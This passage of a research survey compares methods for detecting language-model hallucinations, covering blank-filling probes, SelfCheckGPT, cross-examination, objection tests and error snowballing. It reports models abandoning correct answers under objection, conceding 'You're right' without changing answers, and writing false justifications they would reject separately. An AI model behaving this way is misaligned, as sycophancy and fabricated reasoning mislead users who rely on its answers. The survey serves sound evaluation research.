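SelfCheckGPT needs 20 new passages per text. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* reports an average of 318 tokens for new passages on the same ChatGPT data, and at that length 20 passages come to about 6,400 tokens. The same passages are used to check every sentence in the text. Refilling a blank requires far less new text, but each refill checks only one detail.

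### Short answers, with and without retrieval

Biographies suit the probe well, because they consist largely of names, dates and places. Mündler and colleagues also applied it to shorter question answering, using PopQA, a collection of questions that ask for facts such as someone's occupation or the author of a book. Many of the people, places and works in PopQA are obscure.

The researchers ran this test with the model answering from memory and again with retrieval, in which a search program first looks for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. They found contradictions in both settings.

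A model given a source can still contradict itself, because a search can return a passage about the wrong person, or one about the right person that leaves out the fact in question. The model then answers from what it learned in training, and its answer is as likely to change on a second asking as it would be without the source. Retrieval and the probe thus catch partly different errors, and Mündler and colleagues present theirs as a complement to retrieval. The probe is less useful when the retrieved passage is itself wrong, since a model that copies a false date from the prompt will probably copy it again into the gap.

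### The comparison with SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT works under the same restrictions, so it is the natural comparison. Mündler and colleagues found that their method did better, but they tested only three of SelfCheckGPT's five versions. The first of these compares each sentence with the most similar sentence in every new passage. The second generates multiple-choice questions and checks whether the new passages lead to the same answers as the original. The third looks for words that rarely appear in the new passages.

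These three versions are the weaker ones. In tests by Manakul and colleagues on their own set of GPT-3 biographies, they had AUC-PR scores from 81.96 to 85.63 at finding sentences that were entirely or partly wrong. The two versions missing from the comparison scored 92.50 with an entailment classifier and 93.42 with a language model as judge. Part of the probe's advantage could therefore come from using a language model as judge, and the comparison can't show how much the blank contributed.

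*Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* does include the strongest kind of SelfCheckGPT, and its results favour SelfCheckGPT. The paper's main proposal is to sample the sentences that might come next and use them as extra evidence, but it also measures the older methods without this addition. The detectors were three open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 12 billion and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion. On the texts from Mündler and colleagues, averaged over the four models that wrote them, the AUROC was:

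| Detector | New version of the sentence | SelfCheckGPT | Asking whether the sentence is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The first column shows the method labelled self-contradiction detection, which uses the explain-then-conclude prompts. It did no better than a single yes-or-no question for Llama 3.1 and was close to guessing for Qwen 2.5.

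However, these scores are a poor measure of how well the blank works. The detector sampled another version of the sentence from the preceding text, without a blank. That is close to free continuation, which produced less than a third as many contradictions as the blank in the 2023 comparison. The detector was also a different model from the one that wrote the text, so its answer reflected its own knowledge. Yet the labels recorded whether the original writer had contradicted itself, and an original sentence counted as false whenever it had. Finally, the first method used two new sentences, while SelfCheckGPT used four new passages.

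On material labeled for truth, the results depended heavily on the subject matter. The self-contradiction method scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on the GPT-3 biographies from Manakul and colleagues, hardly better than chance. On a set of plain statements about things like cities, animals and chemical elements, it scored 0.69 with Qwen 2.5, 0.78 with Llama 3.1 and 0.86 with Gemma 3. Small models contain more information about animals than about minor public figures, and a detector that lacks information about a fact can't produce a useful second version of it.

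### Later versions and the lack of a replication

No published replication appears to have had a model from 2025 or 2026 check its own text with the single-blank probe. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* comes closest. The 2026 benchmark *OpenHalDet* doesn't include the probe. Its black-box methods are a measure of how similar the wording of several answers is, a method that has the model state its own confidence, and SelfCheckGPT. The 17.7% figure therefore still comes only from one research group's work with a March 2023 version of ChatGPT.

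Other researchers have developed new methods that test one fact at a time. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) marks names and other key facts in a text, turns each into a question, has a model answer at low temperature, and compares the answer with the original. It also filters out answers in which the model has low confidence. This method is closer to the question-and-answer request than to the fill-in-the-blank request, which found more contradictions in the 2023 test.

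*FactSelfCheck* (2025) also checks individual facts, but it compares them with whole regenerated texts, as SelfCheckGPT does with sentences. It can therefore identify which part of a sentence is wrong, though a regenerated text may still not mention the fact at all. In its tests, corrections were considerably more effective when they were based on facts rather than whole sentences. This is consistent with the Chapais example, where the analyser could reduce the birthplace to "Quebec" because it had the exact detail in dispute.

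## Asking the model to dispute its own claim

A tester can also show the model its full claim, with nothing blanked out, and ask it to find fault with the claim, deny it, defend it or answer questions about it. This method doesn't require a program to choose which detail to remove, and it works on claims that have no convenient detail to remove, such as a statement that one event caused another.

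However, the model may endorse a claim just because it is already in the conversation, or give it up because the tester seems to object. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. They then passed on advice that supposedly came from another model and asked for a final answer. In some trials the conversation still showed Gemma's first answer, while in others they replaced it with "xx".

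Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. When it could see its first answer and got no advice, it never changed it, although the researchers had aimed for questions that it would get wrong about a quarter of the time. But it gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice, which departs from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Neutrally asking the model to reconsider will therefore probably leave its errors uncorrected, while objecting to its answers will probably make it abandon true ones as well as false ones.

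### Asking whether a sentence is false

The simplest version is to ask the model whether a sentence contains an error. Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, tested this on T-REx, the part of LAMA that links Wikipedia sentences to stored facts. The model paraphrased each of 26,803 true sentences, then replaced one object in the paraphrase with a false one. In a sentence about Paul Mounsey's second album, for example, it changed the musician's country of origin from Scotland to Ireland. In a separate request, the same model answered yes or no to whether the sentence contained misinformation.

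GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 21.9% of the false sentences when asked directly and 58.2% when it reasoned step by step first. GPT-4 Turbo's results were almost the same, and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters went from 52.4% to 68.5%. In its reasoning, the model breaks the sentence into parts and states what it has learned about each, for example that Mounsey is Scottish. This probably helps because the model produces its own version of the fact before judging the sentence, much as it would when filling in a blank.

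Reasoning also caused more false alarms. The published precision figures imply that GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged about 4% of the true sentences when asked directly and 11% when it reasoned. It rejected a true sentence about the Dodge Nitro, a car sold in the model years 2007 to 2012, because it gave the production years as 2006 to 2011. Reasoning caught many more errors, but it didn't make a "yes" stronger evidence of one, because in both versions of the test a "yes" was five to six times as common for false sentences as for true ones.

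Low recall with few false alarms suggests that the model tends to approve any claim it is shown, so a yes-or-no answer may hide useful differences in confidence. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, had Qwen2.5-7B answer trivia questions and then judge each of its own answers "true" or "false". The probability it gave to "true" separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85. When the model stated its confidence in words, the AUROC was only 0.56, little better than guessing. Reading the probability of "true" requires more than black-box access, although a tester could estimate it by repeating the question many times at a temperature above zero.

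Another way round the bias is to compare the claim with close variants of it. *Counterfactual Probing for Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2025) defines four kinds of altered statement:

- Factual: Newton, not Einstein, developed the theory of relativity.
- Temporal: the Second World War ended in 1944.
- Quantitative: the human heart has three chambers.
- Logical: wet streets cause rain.

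Kadotani and colleagues used false factual statements, and GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to flag 78% of them when asked directly. If a model accepts both a claim and an altered version that contradicts it, its answers don't help the tester judge either one. The tester therefore has to either make the model choose between them or compare its confidence in each.

### What planted falsehoods can show

GPT-3.5 Turbo caught over 80% of the false sentences about geography and companies, but under 40% of those about people and entertainment. Kadotani and colleagues sorted the sentences into 20 groups by popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views for the subject and object. Recall tended to rise with popularity, with a rank correlation of 0.574. This is a weakness of the method, because models are most likely to invent details about obscure subjects.

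Kadotani and colleagues also tested whether falsehoods written on request resemble the ones a model produces by accident. They hid the object and had GPT-3.5 Turbo fill in the blank ten times at temperature 1.0. Among the wrong answers, they counted how many exactly matched the planted falsehood. The median match rate across types of relation was 3.17%, compared with 0.775% for a random pick from the 129 objects that occur with a typical relation.

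The planted falsehoods are thus about four times as likely as a random candidate, which shows that the model can produce them as errors. They may not be typical errors, though, since about 97% of the wrong refills were something else. A model could also beat the chance rate just by guessing European countries for European musicians. Exact matching, on the other hand, undercounts matches because it misses answers that differ only in wording. The count also leaves out correct refills, so it doesn't measure how often GPT-3.5 Turbo would have got these facts wrong.

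These figures also overstate how well blanks work on natural errors. The refills so rarely reproduced a planted falsehood that a single-blank probe would have contradicted nearly every one. A refill is much more likely to repeat a natural error, because that error comes from the model's own distribution of answers.

The fill-in-the-blank results did help to explain the recall figures. The more often GPT-3.5 Turbo filled a gap correctly, the more often it recognised the false version of the sentence. A direct question works best when the model has learned the right answer, but many natural errors occur because it hasn't.

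### Cross-examination

A single question gives the model only one chance to contradict itself. In *LM vs LM* (2023), Cohen, Hamri and colleagues borrow cross-examination from the courts. One model makes a claim, and an examiner, which can be the same model, writes questions about it. The first model answers, and the examiner may ask follow-up questions for up to five turns before judging the claim correct or incorrect. If the examiner reaches no clear verdict, the claim counts as rejected.

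In one example, the model's claim is that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When asked who the god of marriage is, the model answers Hymenaeus and describes Hera as the goddess of marriage. The examiner then rejects the claim.

Cohen and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four collections and turned the models' answers into claims. The table compares two ways for ChatGPT to check its own claims. In the first, it answers yes or no when asked whether it is sure. In the second, it is cross-examined three times and the majority verdict decides.

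| Questions | Recall, "are you sure?" | Recall, cross-examination | Precision, "are you sure?" | Precision, cross-examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 25.2% | 75.8% | 82.3% | 86.6% |
| TriviaQA | 17.9% | 80.8% | 79.9% | 84.5% |
| Natural Questions | 29.1% | 76.1% | 85.2% | 82.3% |
| PopQA | 35.7% | 84.0% | 78.4% | 87.0% |

Cross-examination caught two to five times as many false claims at similar precision. These were natural errors, which makes the result more convincing than one based on planted falsehoods. Cohen and colleagues also tested false answers that ChatGPT had written on request. The examiner rejected 87% to 99% of them, a higher share than for natural errors in each of the four collections. Kadotani and colleagues' 58.2% is therefore probably too high an estimate for natural errors.

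The contribution of the follow-up questions is less clear. Cohen and colleagues report that removing them cut GPT-3's F1 on Natural Questions from 78.0 to 68.3. But the 78.0 came from a majority vote over three examinations, and a single examination with follow-up questions scored 68.5. The three examinations differed because the program sampled the follow-up questions, so the version without them was probably a single examination too. In that case, voting accounts for nearly all of the 9.7-point difference.

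The examiner's first questions seem useful. In a sample of 96 examinations, 87.5% of ChatGPT's correct detections included a question about something that must be true if the claim is true. Such a question can expose an error that the model would repeat if simply asked for the same detail again.

This method fails when the model's false answers are consistent with each other. In about 80% of the sampled cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the model being questioned had also answered at least one question wrongly. One of these claims was that an octahedron has eight vertices. When asked how many it has, the model again said eight and added that three edges meet at each. An octahedron has six vertices, with four edges meeting at each. The model's answers were consistent because they described a cube.

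### Changing how the answer begins

The rewording test by Joo and colleagues lets a tester express doubt without showing the model its claim. They asked GPT-3 a question, then asked it again with the start of the answer already written, either "I am not sure but it could be" or "It must be". On 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, the uncertain opening left 88% of the true answers and 45% of the false ones unchanged. The confident opening left 83% and 33% unchanged.

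The confident opening worked about as well as the uncertain one, so the method probably works because the wording changes, as in the fill-in-the-blank probe, rather than because the model expresses doubt. The advantage over other methods varied. On the full HotpotQA test, the confident opening had an AUROC of 0.746 and the uncertain one 0.727, while the token probabilities of the original answer scored 0.739. On Natural Questions, the uncertain opening scored 0.741 and the token probabilities 0.680.

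When the model kept its answer, the change in its confidence barely distinguished true answers from false ones, with most AUROCs near 0.5.

### When the model gives way

Telling a model that its claim is wrong introduces a different problem. Models tend to agree with users even at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2023 study by Laban and colleagues, asking "Are you sure?" changed 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. A change rate like this doesn't show whether a model is correcting its errors or backing down whenever someone objects.

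Tran separated the objection from the answer that a user might suggest. Of 200 trivia questions, Qwen2.5-7B first got 119 right and 81 wrong. The next message varied:

| Next message | Right answers lost, of 119 | Wrong answers corrected, of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer again | 5 | 0 |
| "I think that's wrong" | 71 | 12 |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| States the right answer | 10 | 57 |

The bare objection turned six right answers wrong for every wrong answer it corrected. When the user stated an answer, the model adopted it in most cases, and did so nearly as readily when that meant giving up a right answer as when it meant gaining one. Gupta and colleagues found the same tendency in three other models. Naming an answer in the objection raised the share of replies that matched it by 14 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model and the form of the test. A tester who asks "Wasn't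 it 1960?" is therefore partly measuring the effect of mentioning 1960.

Arguments can make a model abandon a correct answer without any sign of disapproval. In *Who Flips?* (2026), Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues had models write arguments for the wrong options in 2,052 multiple-choice questions. In a fresh session, they asked each model the question and, if it answered correctly, showed it one of its own arguments without identifying the source. The seven models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) of their correct answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. Telling a model that it had written the argument raised the rate by an average of 7.1 percentage points, which matters for any probe that asks a model to criticise its claim and then shows it the criticism.

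The models usually argued against their own claims when asked, even when the claims were correct. On average, they refused 13.5% of these requests on questions they had answered correctly and 11.6% on questions they had got wrong. GPT-5.1 almost never refused. A model's ability to write a case against its own claim is therefore almost no evidence that the claim is false.

### Giving the model room to check

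An objection can also lead a model to correct a wrong answer. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open models multiple-choice questions and replied to each answer, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model then wrote a reply of limited length before choosing again. With a limit of 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B gave up 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it gave up 13.6% and corrected 43.2%.

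Whether the challenge improves accuracy depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is the share of right first answers, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k the share of right answers that it gives up, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

The challenge raises accuracy only if a, the share of first answers that are right, is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that threshold is 76%. Its first answers were right 66% of the time, and the challenge raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. A more accurate model with the same c and k could become less accurate when challenged, because it has more right answers to lose.

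Lee also found that a model can concede an error without changing its answer. OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right", but it changed only about a fifth of its correct answers. A tester should therefore ask for the answer again rather than rely on the concession.

Tran's results were much worse than Lee's, and the type of question may explain part of the gap. A model can often use reasoning to solve a physics problem or rule out options in a multiple-choice question, but not to derive a birth date it never learned.

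In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) looked for such checking in newer models. They replayed conversations with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about 760,000 times, with and without an objection, to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. On moral questions, the models' rankings for resistance to a stated opposite opinion were almost unrelated to their rankings when the answer was merely disputed. GPT-5 mini moved 38 points when given the opposite opinion and 5 when its answer was disputed, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 13 and 22.

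Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded very differently when their answers to arithmetic problems were disputed. Under a mild dispute, Sonnet gave up wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones. After most civil objections, it redid the calculation in 70% to 91% of its replies, up from 15% without an objection, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. Haiku, faced with an opposing opinion, gave up right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. When it showed no calculation, it changed its answer 98% of the time.

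### Which challenges separate true from false

A challenge is useful only if it makes the model reject or change false claims more often than true ones. The published results allow a rough comparison, but small differences between rows mean little because the rows come from different models and questions.

| Challenge | False claims flagged | True claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Is this sentence false? Reason first (GPT-3.5 Turbo, planted errors) | 58% | 11% |
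| Cross-examination (ChatGPT, PopQA) | 84% | 15% |
| "Are you sure?", yes or no (ChatGPT, PopQA) | 36% | 12% |
| Answer again, starting "It must be" (GPT-3, HotpotQA) | 67% | 17% |
| "I don't think that's right", long reply (Qwen3-4B) | at least 43% | 14% |
| "I don't think that's right", short reply (Qwen3-4B) | at least 12% | 8% |
| "I think that's wrong" (Qwen2.5-7B, trivia) | at least 15% | 60% |

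The "at least" figures count only wrong answers that became right, but a tester would also notice a switch from one wrong answer to another. Even with those switches included, the bare objection in the last row would still be a poor test. If Qwen2.5-7B had changed all its wrong answers, it would have changed them only 1.7 times as often as its right ones.

The methods that best separate true claims from false ones have the model restate the fact, or state related facts, without suggesting that it was wrong. Bare objections, suggested answers and one-sided arguments mostly measure compliance, unless the model responds by working out the answer again. A tester who still wants to use an objection should first try it on claims known to be true, because the rate at which the model abandons them is the false-alarm rate.

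Even a fresh calculation is less reliable when the text before it supports the error. Huang and Zhang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a wrong answer to defend, either as a bare value or at the end of a full derivation with one corrupted step. Two messages disputing the answer were 29 and 41 points less effective at getting the model to abandon it when the derivation was included.

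## Why an error repeated through a text can pass the test

A refill depends on its prompt, which usually includes part of the text under test. When the model is given the prefix, it fills the blank with the value v with probability p(v | prefix) rather than p(v). If the prefix already contains a false detail, the model will probably repeat it, and the two answers will match.

Suppose a model writes a biography of an obscure chemist and wrongly gives her birthplace as Lyon. If asked for her birthplace with no other text in the prompt, the model would answer Lyon with probability 0.3. But the biography opens by calling her "a Lyon-born chemist", and including that sentence in the prompt raises the probability to 0.97.

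| Chance of a refill that conflicts with "Lyon" | No context | Opening sentence in view |
|---|---|---|
| One refill | 70% | 3% |
| At least one of five refills | 99.8% | 14% |

Without the opening sentence in view, a single refill has a 70% chance of producing a conflict. With it in view, it would take 40 refills to reach the same chance, and at temperature 0 the model would answer Lyon every time.

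An earlier mention also makes a match almost useless as evidence that a statement is true. Suppose that half of the birthplaces the model states are true, and that it repeats a true one with probability 0.9 without context and 0.99 after an earlier mention. Without context, a match raises the probability that the birthplace is true from 50% to 75%. After an earlier mention, a match raises that probability only to 50.5%.

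Raising the probability of Lyon from 0.3 to 0.97 doesn't require a large change in the model's scores. The odds on Lyon increase by a factor of about 75, but odds grow exponentially with scores, so Lyon's score has to rise by only 4.3 points (ln 75) relative to the other cities' scores.

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, measured how misleading text shifts a model's answers. They took 3,000 questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the supporting passages to include plausible errors. They sampled 15 answers per question from three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The share of right answers varied widely from question to question without a passage, but clustered near zero with a misleading one. The models gave mostly wrong answers to some questions they had mostly got right without a passage, and their measured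 uncertainty on these stayed low.

In one example, Qwen2.5-7B answered "Joe Biden" when asked who the president of the United States was. Given a passage claiming that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it answered with that name instead. It was more confident in the wrong answer, as the top token's lead over the next candidate grew from 4.8 points to 13.2.

These passages came from another model and dealt directly with the question, so they may mislead more than an ordinary prefix does. But a model's own words can also keep it from changing its answer. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 never changed its first answer when that answer was still visible, unless it received advice.

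The prefix can also help detect errors when the earlier text is true. Zhou and colleagues found that models given correct passages answered many questions correctly in nearly every sample. If a biography correctly says that a man comes from Quebec and later wrongly puts his birth in Ontario, the prefix makes the model more likely to refill the blank with "Quebec", which exposes the error. Removing the prefix would therefore catch some additional errors but miss some that the test now catches.

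### Restated details, implied details and false premises

A repeated error is a false statement that other sentences of the same text restate, as in the Lyon example, or presuppose. The restatement is often a short phrase, such as "her native Lyon", that a program may never select for testing. CompactIE found an average of 1.6 triples per sentence in the texts that Mündler and colleagues tested. A phrase that CompactIE misses never becomes a blank, but it stays in the prefix of every later sentence and can help the same error pass the test there.

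An earlier sentence can also imply the missing detail without stating it. The false sentence about Hisashi Iwakuma, the baseball pitcher from the first section, placed him with the Tokyo Yakult Swallows of Japan's Central League. If the prefix mentions only the league, a model asked for his team will tend to pick one of that league's six clubs and so miss his real former team, the Rakuten Golden Eagles of the Pacific League. If the prefix adds that his home ground was Meiji Jingu Stadium, only the Swallows fit. Searching the prefix for the team's name would not reveal either clue.

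Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, offer a simple account of how such hints combine. Let o be a phrase in the output, s the input, and h any set of words that appear in order in the input, whether or not they are next to each other. The association Ψ(o, h) is the amount by which the presence of h raises the log-probability of o. Then

log P(o | s) = log P(o) + Σ Ψ(o, h)

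where the sum runs over every such h in the input. Adding logarithms means multiplying probabilities, so two hints that each triple the probability of a phrase make it nine times as likely. The formula assumes that the hints occur independently. A team's league and stadium don't, so adding up their effects would count some of the same information twice.

Hints in the prefix can push a refill towards an error by association alone, even if they don't logically imply it. Sun and colleagues added a sentence to a text about a singer, saying that he had never watched *The Lion King*. This made OLMo-7B more likely to continue with "Elton John", because John wrote songs for the film.

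A false premise has a different effect, because later sentences, and the blanks made from them, assume it is true. If a text wrongly calls the chemist a painter, its later sentences may describe her teachers, her style and the gallery that held her first exhibition. The model may well name a different gallery when asked again, and the probe will then flag the gallery, but none of these blanks tests whether she was a painter.

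One text that Mündler and colleagues print shows this. Llama 2 described Prince Albert of Saxe-Altenburg as the last reigning duke of that small German state. In the text, he modernised the duchy, supported artists, sided with Austria in the war of 1866, lost his lands to Prussia and went into exile. In fact, Albert never ruled, and the duchy lasted until 1918.

In the sentence under test, he was known for conservative views and support for the Austrian monarchy, but in the refill he was known for liberal policies and support for the arts. ChatGPT, acting as the analyser, detected the conflict and deleted the sentence. The probe worked as designed, but the refill seems to have drawn on the invented reign in the prefix, and the comparison did not test whether that reign had happened.

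Another example concerns a song called "American Life", which Vicuna-13B attributed to the rock band Yes and to a 1986 album of the same name. In the original text, the song reached number 9 in the American charts, and in the refill it reached number 21. The repair left the sentence "The song charted on the Billboard Hot 100." This removed the false number, but the sentence is still false because Yes never released such an album.

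A false premise is hardest to detect when it leads to facts that the model has learned well. If a text confuses an obscure John Smith with a famous one, the model may fill every later blank with the famous man's details. Its refills will then agree with the text, even though those details are true of the famous man and not the obscure one.

### Which sentences the model sees

Whether a repeated error affects a refill depends on where the repetition is relative to the blank. The single-blank probe hides everything after the prefix except the triple's subject and relation. Other methods, such as Munakata and colleagues' multiple-blank exam, leave text visible on both sides of a blank.

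| Where the detail also appears | Blank with only the prefix | Blank with text on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| In an earlier sentence | Can affect the refill | Can affect the refill |
| Elsewhere in the same sentence | Hidden, unless in the subject or relation | Can affect the refill |
| In a later sentence | Hidden | Can affect the refill |

The right-hand column applies only to repetitions that the tester leaves unmasked. Masking every mention of Lyon removes the restatements, but it may leave hints such as the name of a Lyon school.

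A single-blank probe is therefore most likely to catch an error at its first mention, since later repetitions can't influence the refill. If the blank covers the biography's first mention of the birthplace, the model fills in Lyon with a probability near 0.3. Later mentions are much harder to catch. A person who sees the first one flagged can check the rest, but Mündler and colleagues' system repairs each sentence separately. They note that it compares only two versions of a sentence at the same position, and they leave contradictions between different positions to future work.

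Munakata and colleagues observe that the single-blank method does not guard against snowballing in the original text. They also point out that if an exam answer repeats a snowballed error from the original, the comparison treats the error as a fact. The next section, "Hiding many details at once and correcting for earlier errors", describes what they did about it.

Repeating the repair could help, although this is an inference from how the program works. Each round tests every sentence against the text as it stood at the start of that round, and the next round takes its prefixes from the revised text. If the first round removes the first mention of Lyon, the next round can test the second mention without that earlier cue.

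The process would remove roughly one mention of a repeated error per round. Suppose the text states the false birthplace three times, each in a sentence that becomes a blank. With sampled refills, the earliest remaining mention has a 70% chance of a conflict in each round, and any later mention has a 3% chance. Even with a perfect analyser, three rounds would remove all three mentions only about 39% of the time.

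Mündler and colleagues didn't measure this effect. They rewrote ChatGPT's text in rounds and had removed 69.3% of its contradictions after the first round, 74.5% after the second and 75.8% after the third. These totals don't distinguish contradictions left over from an earlier round from errors that were exposed only once the text before them had been corrected.

### Claims that a model rejects in a fresh session

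In the Lyon example, the model is unsure of the birthplace. Earlier text can also lead a model to state things that it would call false if asked separately. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, demonstrated this with three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- Is a given number prime? The numbers lay between 1,000 and 20,000, and all of them were prime.
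- Did any US senator represent a given state and attend a given college? The answer was always no.
- Given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from one named city to another? The answer was again always no.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, then justified the answer. When the answer was wrong, the justification contained a false claim that was easy to check. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 was not prime, because it equalled 13 × 745. The researchers then asked the same model about such claims in a new session. When they asked GPT-4 whether 9,677 was divisible by 13, it answered no.

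| Questions | ChatGPT: answers wrong | ChatGPT: false claims recognised | GPT-4: answers wrong | GPT-4: false claims recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Prime numbers | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 68.6% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Average | 60.1% | 67.4% | 83.4% | 87.0% |

(The published count for ChatGPT on senators, 98 out of 153, works out at 64%, not 68.6%. This hardly affects the average.)

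If ignorance had caused these false claims, the models should have accepted them in the new session too. The flight questions are the clearest case because the prompt listed every flight both times. GPT-4 had the same information when it invented a flight from city K to city G as when it later denied that the flight existed. The surrounding text had changed, since in the first session it included GPT-4's own "Yes" and the start of a route.

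Zhang and colleagues attribute the initial mistake to the model giving its answer before its justification. The model has to choose "Yes" or "No" in a single step, but testing whether a number is prime or finding a route takes many steps. Once it has written the wrong word, any justification that fits has to be false. They suggest that models go on to write such justifications because training teaches them to write text consistent with what came before.

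One objection is that every claim in the second session was false, so a model that habitually answered "no" would have appeared to recognise every error. ChatGPT had no such habit on the prime numbers, where it recognised only 36.9% of the false claims. The habit is harder to rule out for GPT-4, because its scores were high and there is no score on true claims to compare them with.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.9 made little difference. The models made about as many mistakes as before, and the average recognition rate was 66.8% for ChatGPT and 84.9% for GPT-4. More random sampling is therefore unlikely to keep a misleading prefix from affecting a refill.

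Asking the models to reason step by step before answering had a much larger effect. ChatGPT's average error rate fell from 60.1% to 9.4%, and GPT-4's from 83.4% to 3.9%. Models that routinely reason before they answer should therefore avoid many of these mistakes. But in 55 of the 58 cases where GPT-4 still answered wrongly, its reasoning contained a false claim that it recognised as false when asked about it separately. A false step early in the reasoning can mislead a model just as a false "Yes" can.

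This experiment shows that a model can write a claim even when it has the information needed to reject it. The results can't be used to estimate how often snowballing occurs in a biography, because the experiment used direct questions with the claim in view instead of blanks, and its questions were designed to provoke hasty answers. A blank shown with the original prefix recreates the conditions that produced such a claim, so it may miss an error that the model would reject in a new session. The methods in "Checking each claim without showing the model its text" remove those conditions, but they can't help with false answers that the model also gives in a new session. "Errors the model gives every time it is asked" covers those answers.

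### False claims that follow other false claims

In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (July 2026), Chakrabarti looked for snowballing in longer answers from the Qwen3 family of models, using prompts on 401 topics. Claude, with access to web search, split each answer into claims and labelled them as supported or not.

A false claim may follow another simply because the model knows little about the whole topic. To reduce this problem, Chakrabarti also calculated the results for responses that contained both true and false claims:

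| Model size (parameters) | Next claim false, after a true claim | Next claim false, after a false claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The larger models made fewer false claims in both columns, and from 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the difference between the columns stayed at 20 or 21 percentage points. The ratio rose, as the study's title says, because false claims after true ones became rarer. The rise therefore doesn't show that each mistake led to more false claims in a larger model.

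The pattern didn't depend on random sampling. When the models always took the top-scoring token on a subset of 32 prompts, the ratio ranged from 1.43 to 2.14.

These ratios still don't prove that one false claim causes the next. A response can be accurate about a scientist's discoveries and wrong about her childhood, and the childhood errors will tend to appear together even if none of them led to another. In a more direct test, Chakrabarti altered the models' token probabilities in the gap between two consecutive false claims, using a larger model as the reference. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. But the test used only pairs whose second claim was already false, and some of those claims would have been true if the model had generated them again without the change. Even after a false claim, the 8-billion-parameter model's next claim was false only half the time.

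False claims also became more common towards the end of a response. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the estimated rate rose from 11% at the start to 28% at the end. Later sentences have the longest prefixes, so the context in a single-blank probe is most misleading where errors are most frequent.

The 8-billion-parameter model was most uncertain at the first token of the first false claim. The entropy of its next-token distribution averaged 0.57 just before the claim, 1.39 at that token and 0.63 afterwards. This supports testing an error at its first mention, where refilling the blank makes the model repeat the uncertain choice.

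### What the drop in semantic entropy measures

Chakrabarti also measured semantic entropy, which is low when a model's sampled answers agree in meaning. It was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim. Across the four models, these later false claims outnumbered first ones by almost four to one (10,900 to 2,858). For the 8-billion-parameter model alone, the ratio was about 2.2 to one.

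A misleading prefix can't explain this. The test compared each claim with 25 complete responses to the original prompt, which the models generated without the earlier text, so none of them had to continue from the false claim.

The scoring method may also explain the low entropy. A classifier labeled each new response as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither, and the entropy measured the spread over these three labels. If nearly all the responses omit a detail, nearly all get the "neither" label and the entropy is low. With 24 "neither" labels and one other, the entropy is 0.17, which is also the average for the 8-billion-parameter model's later false claims.

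Low entropy may therefore mean that the other responses gave a different account, not that they repeated the error. A response that doesn't contain an invented claim is unlikely to contain later inventions that build on it. The best version of SelfCheckGPT would flag these later inventions, because it counts it against a sentence when other responses don't mention what the sentence says.

The published comparison also gives scores only for false claims. A lower score on some of them does no harm if true claims score even lower.

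The result is therefore weak evidence about blanks, which Chakrabarti didn't test. A blank would force the model to supply the detail instead of passing over it, but a false claim in the text before the blank could still influence the answer. The entropy test also used no model larger than 8 billion parameters, and no human checked a sample of Claude's labels.

### Errors passed from one agent to another

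The text that misleads a model may also come from another model. In a chain of AI agents, each agent works from the previous one's output, often without seeing the original sources. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. The researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, the analyst calculated changes and ratios, the writer turned the results into prose, and the reviewer checked the report for internal consistency.

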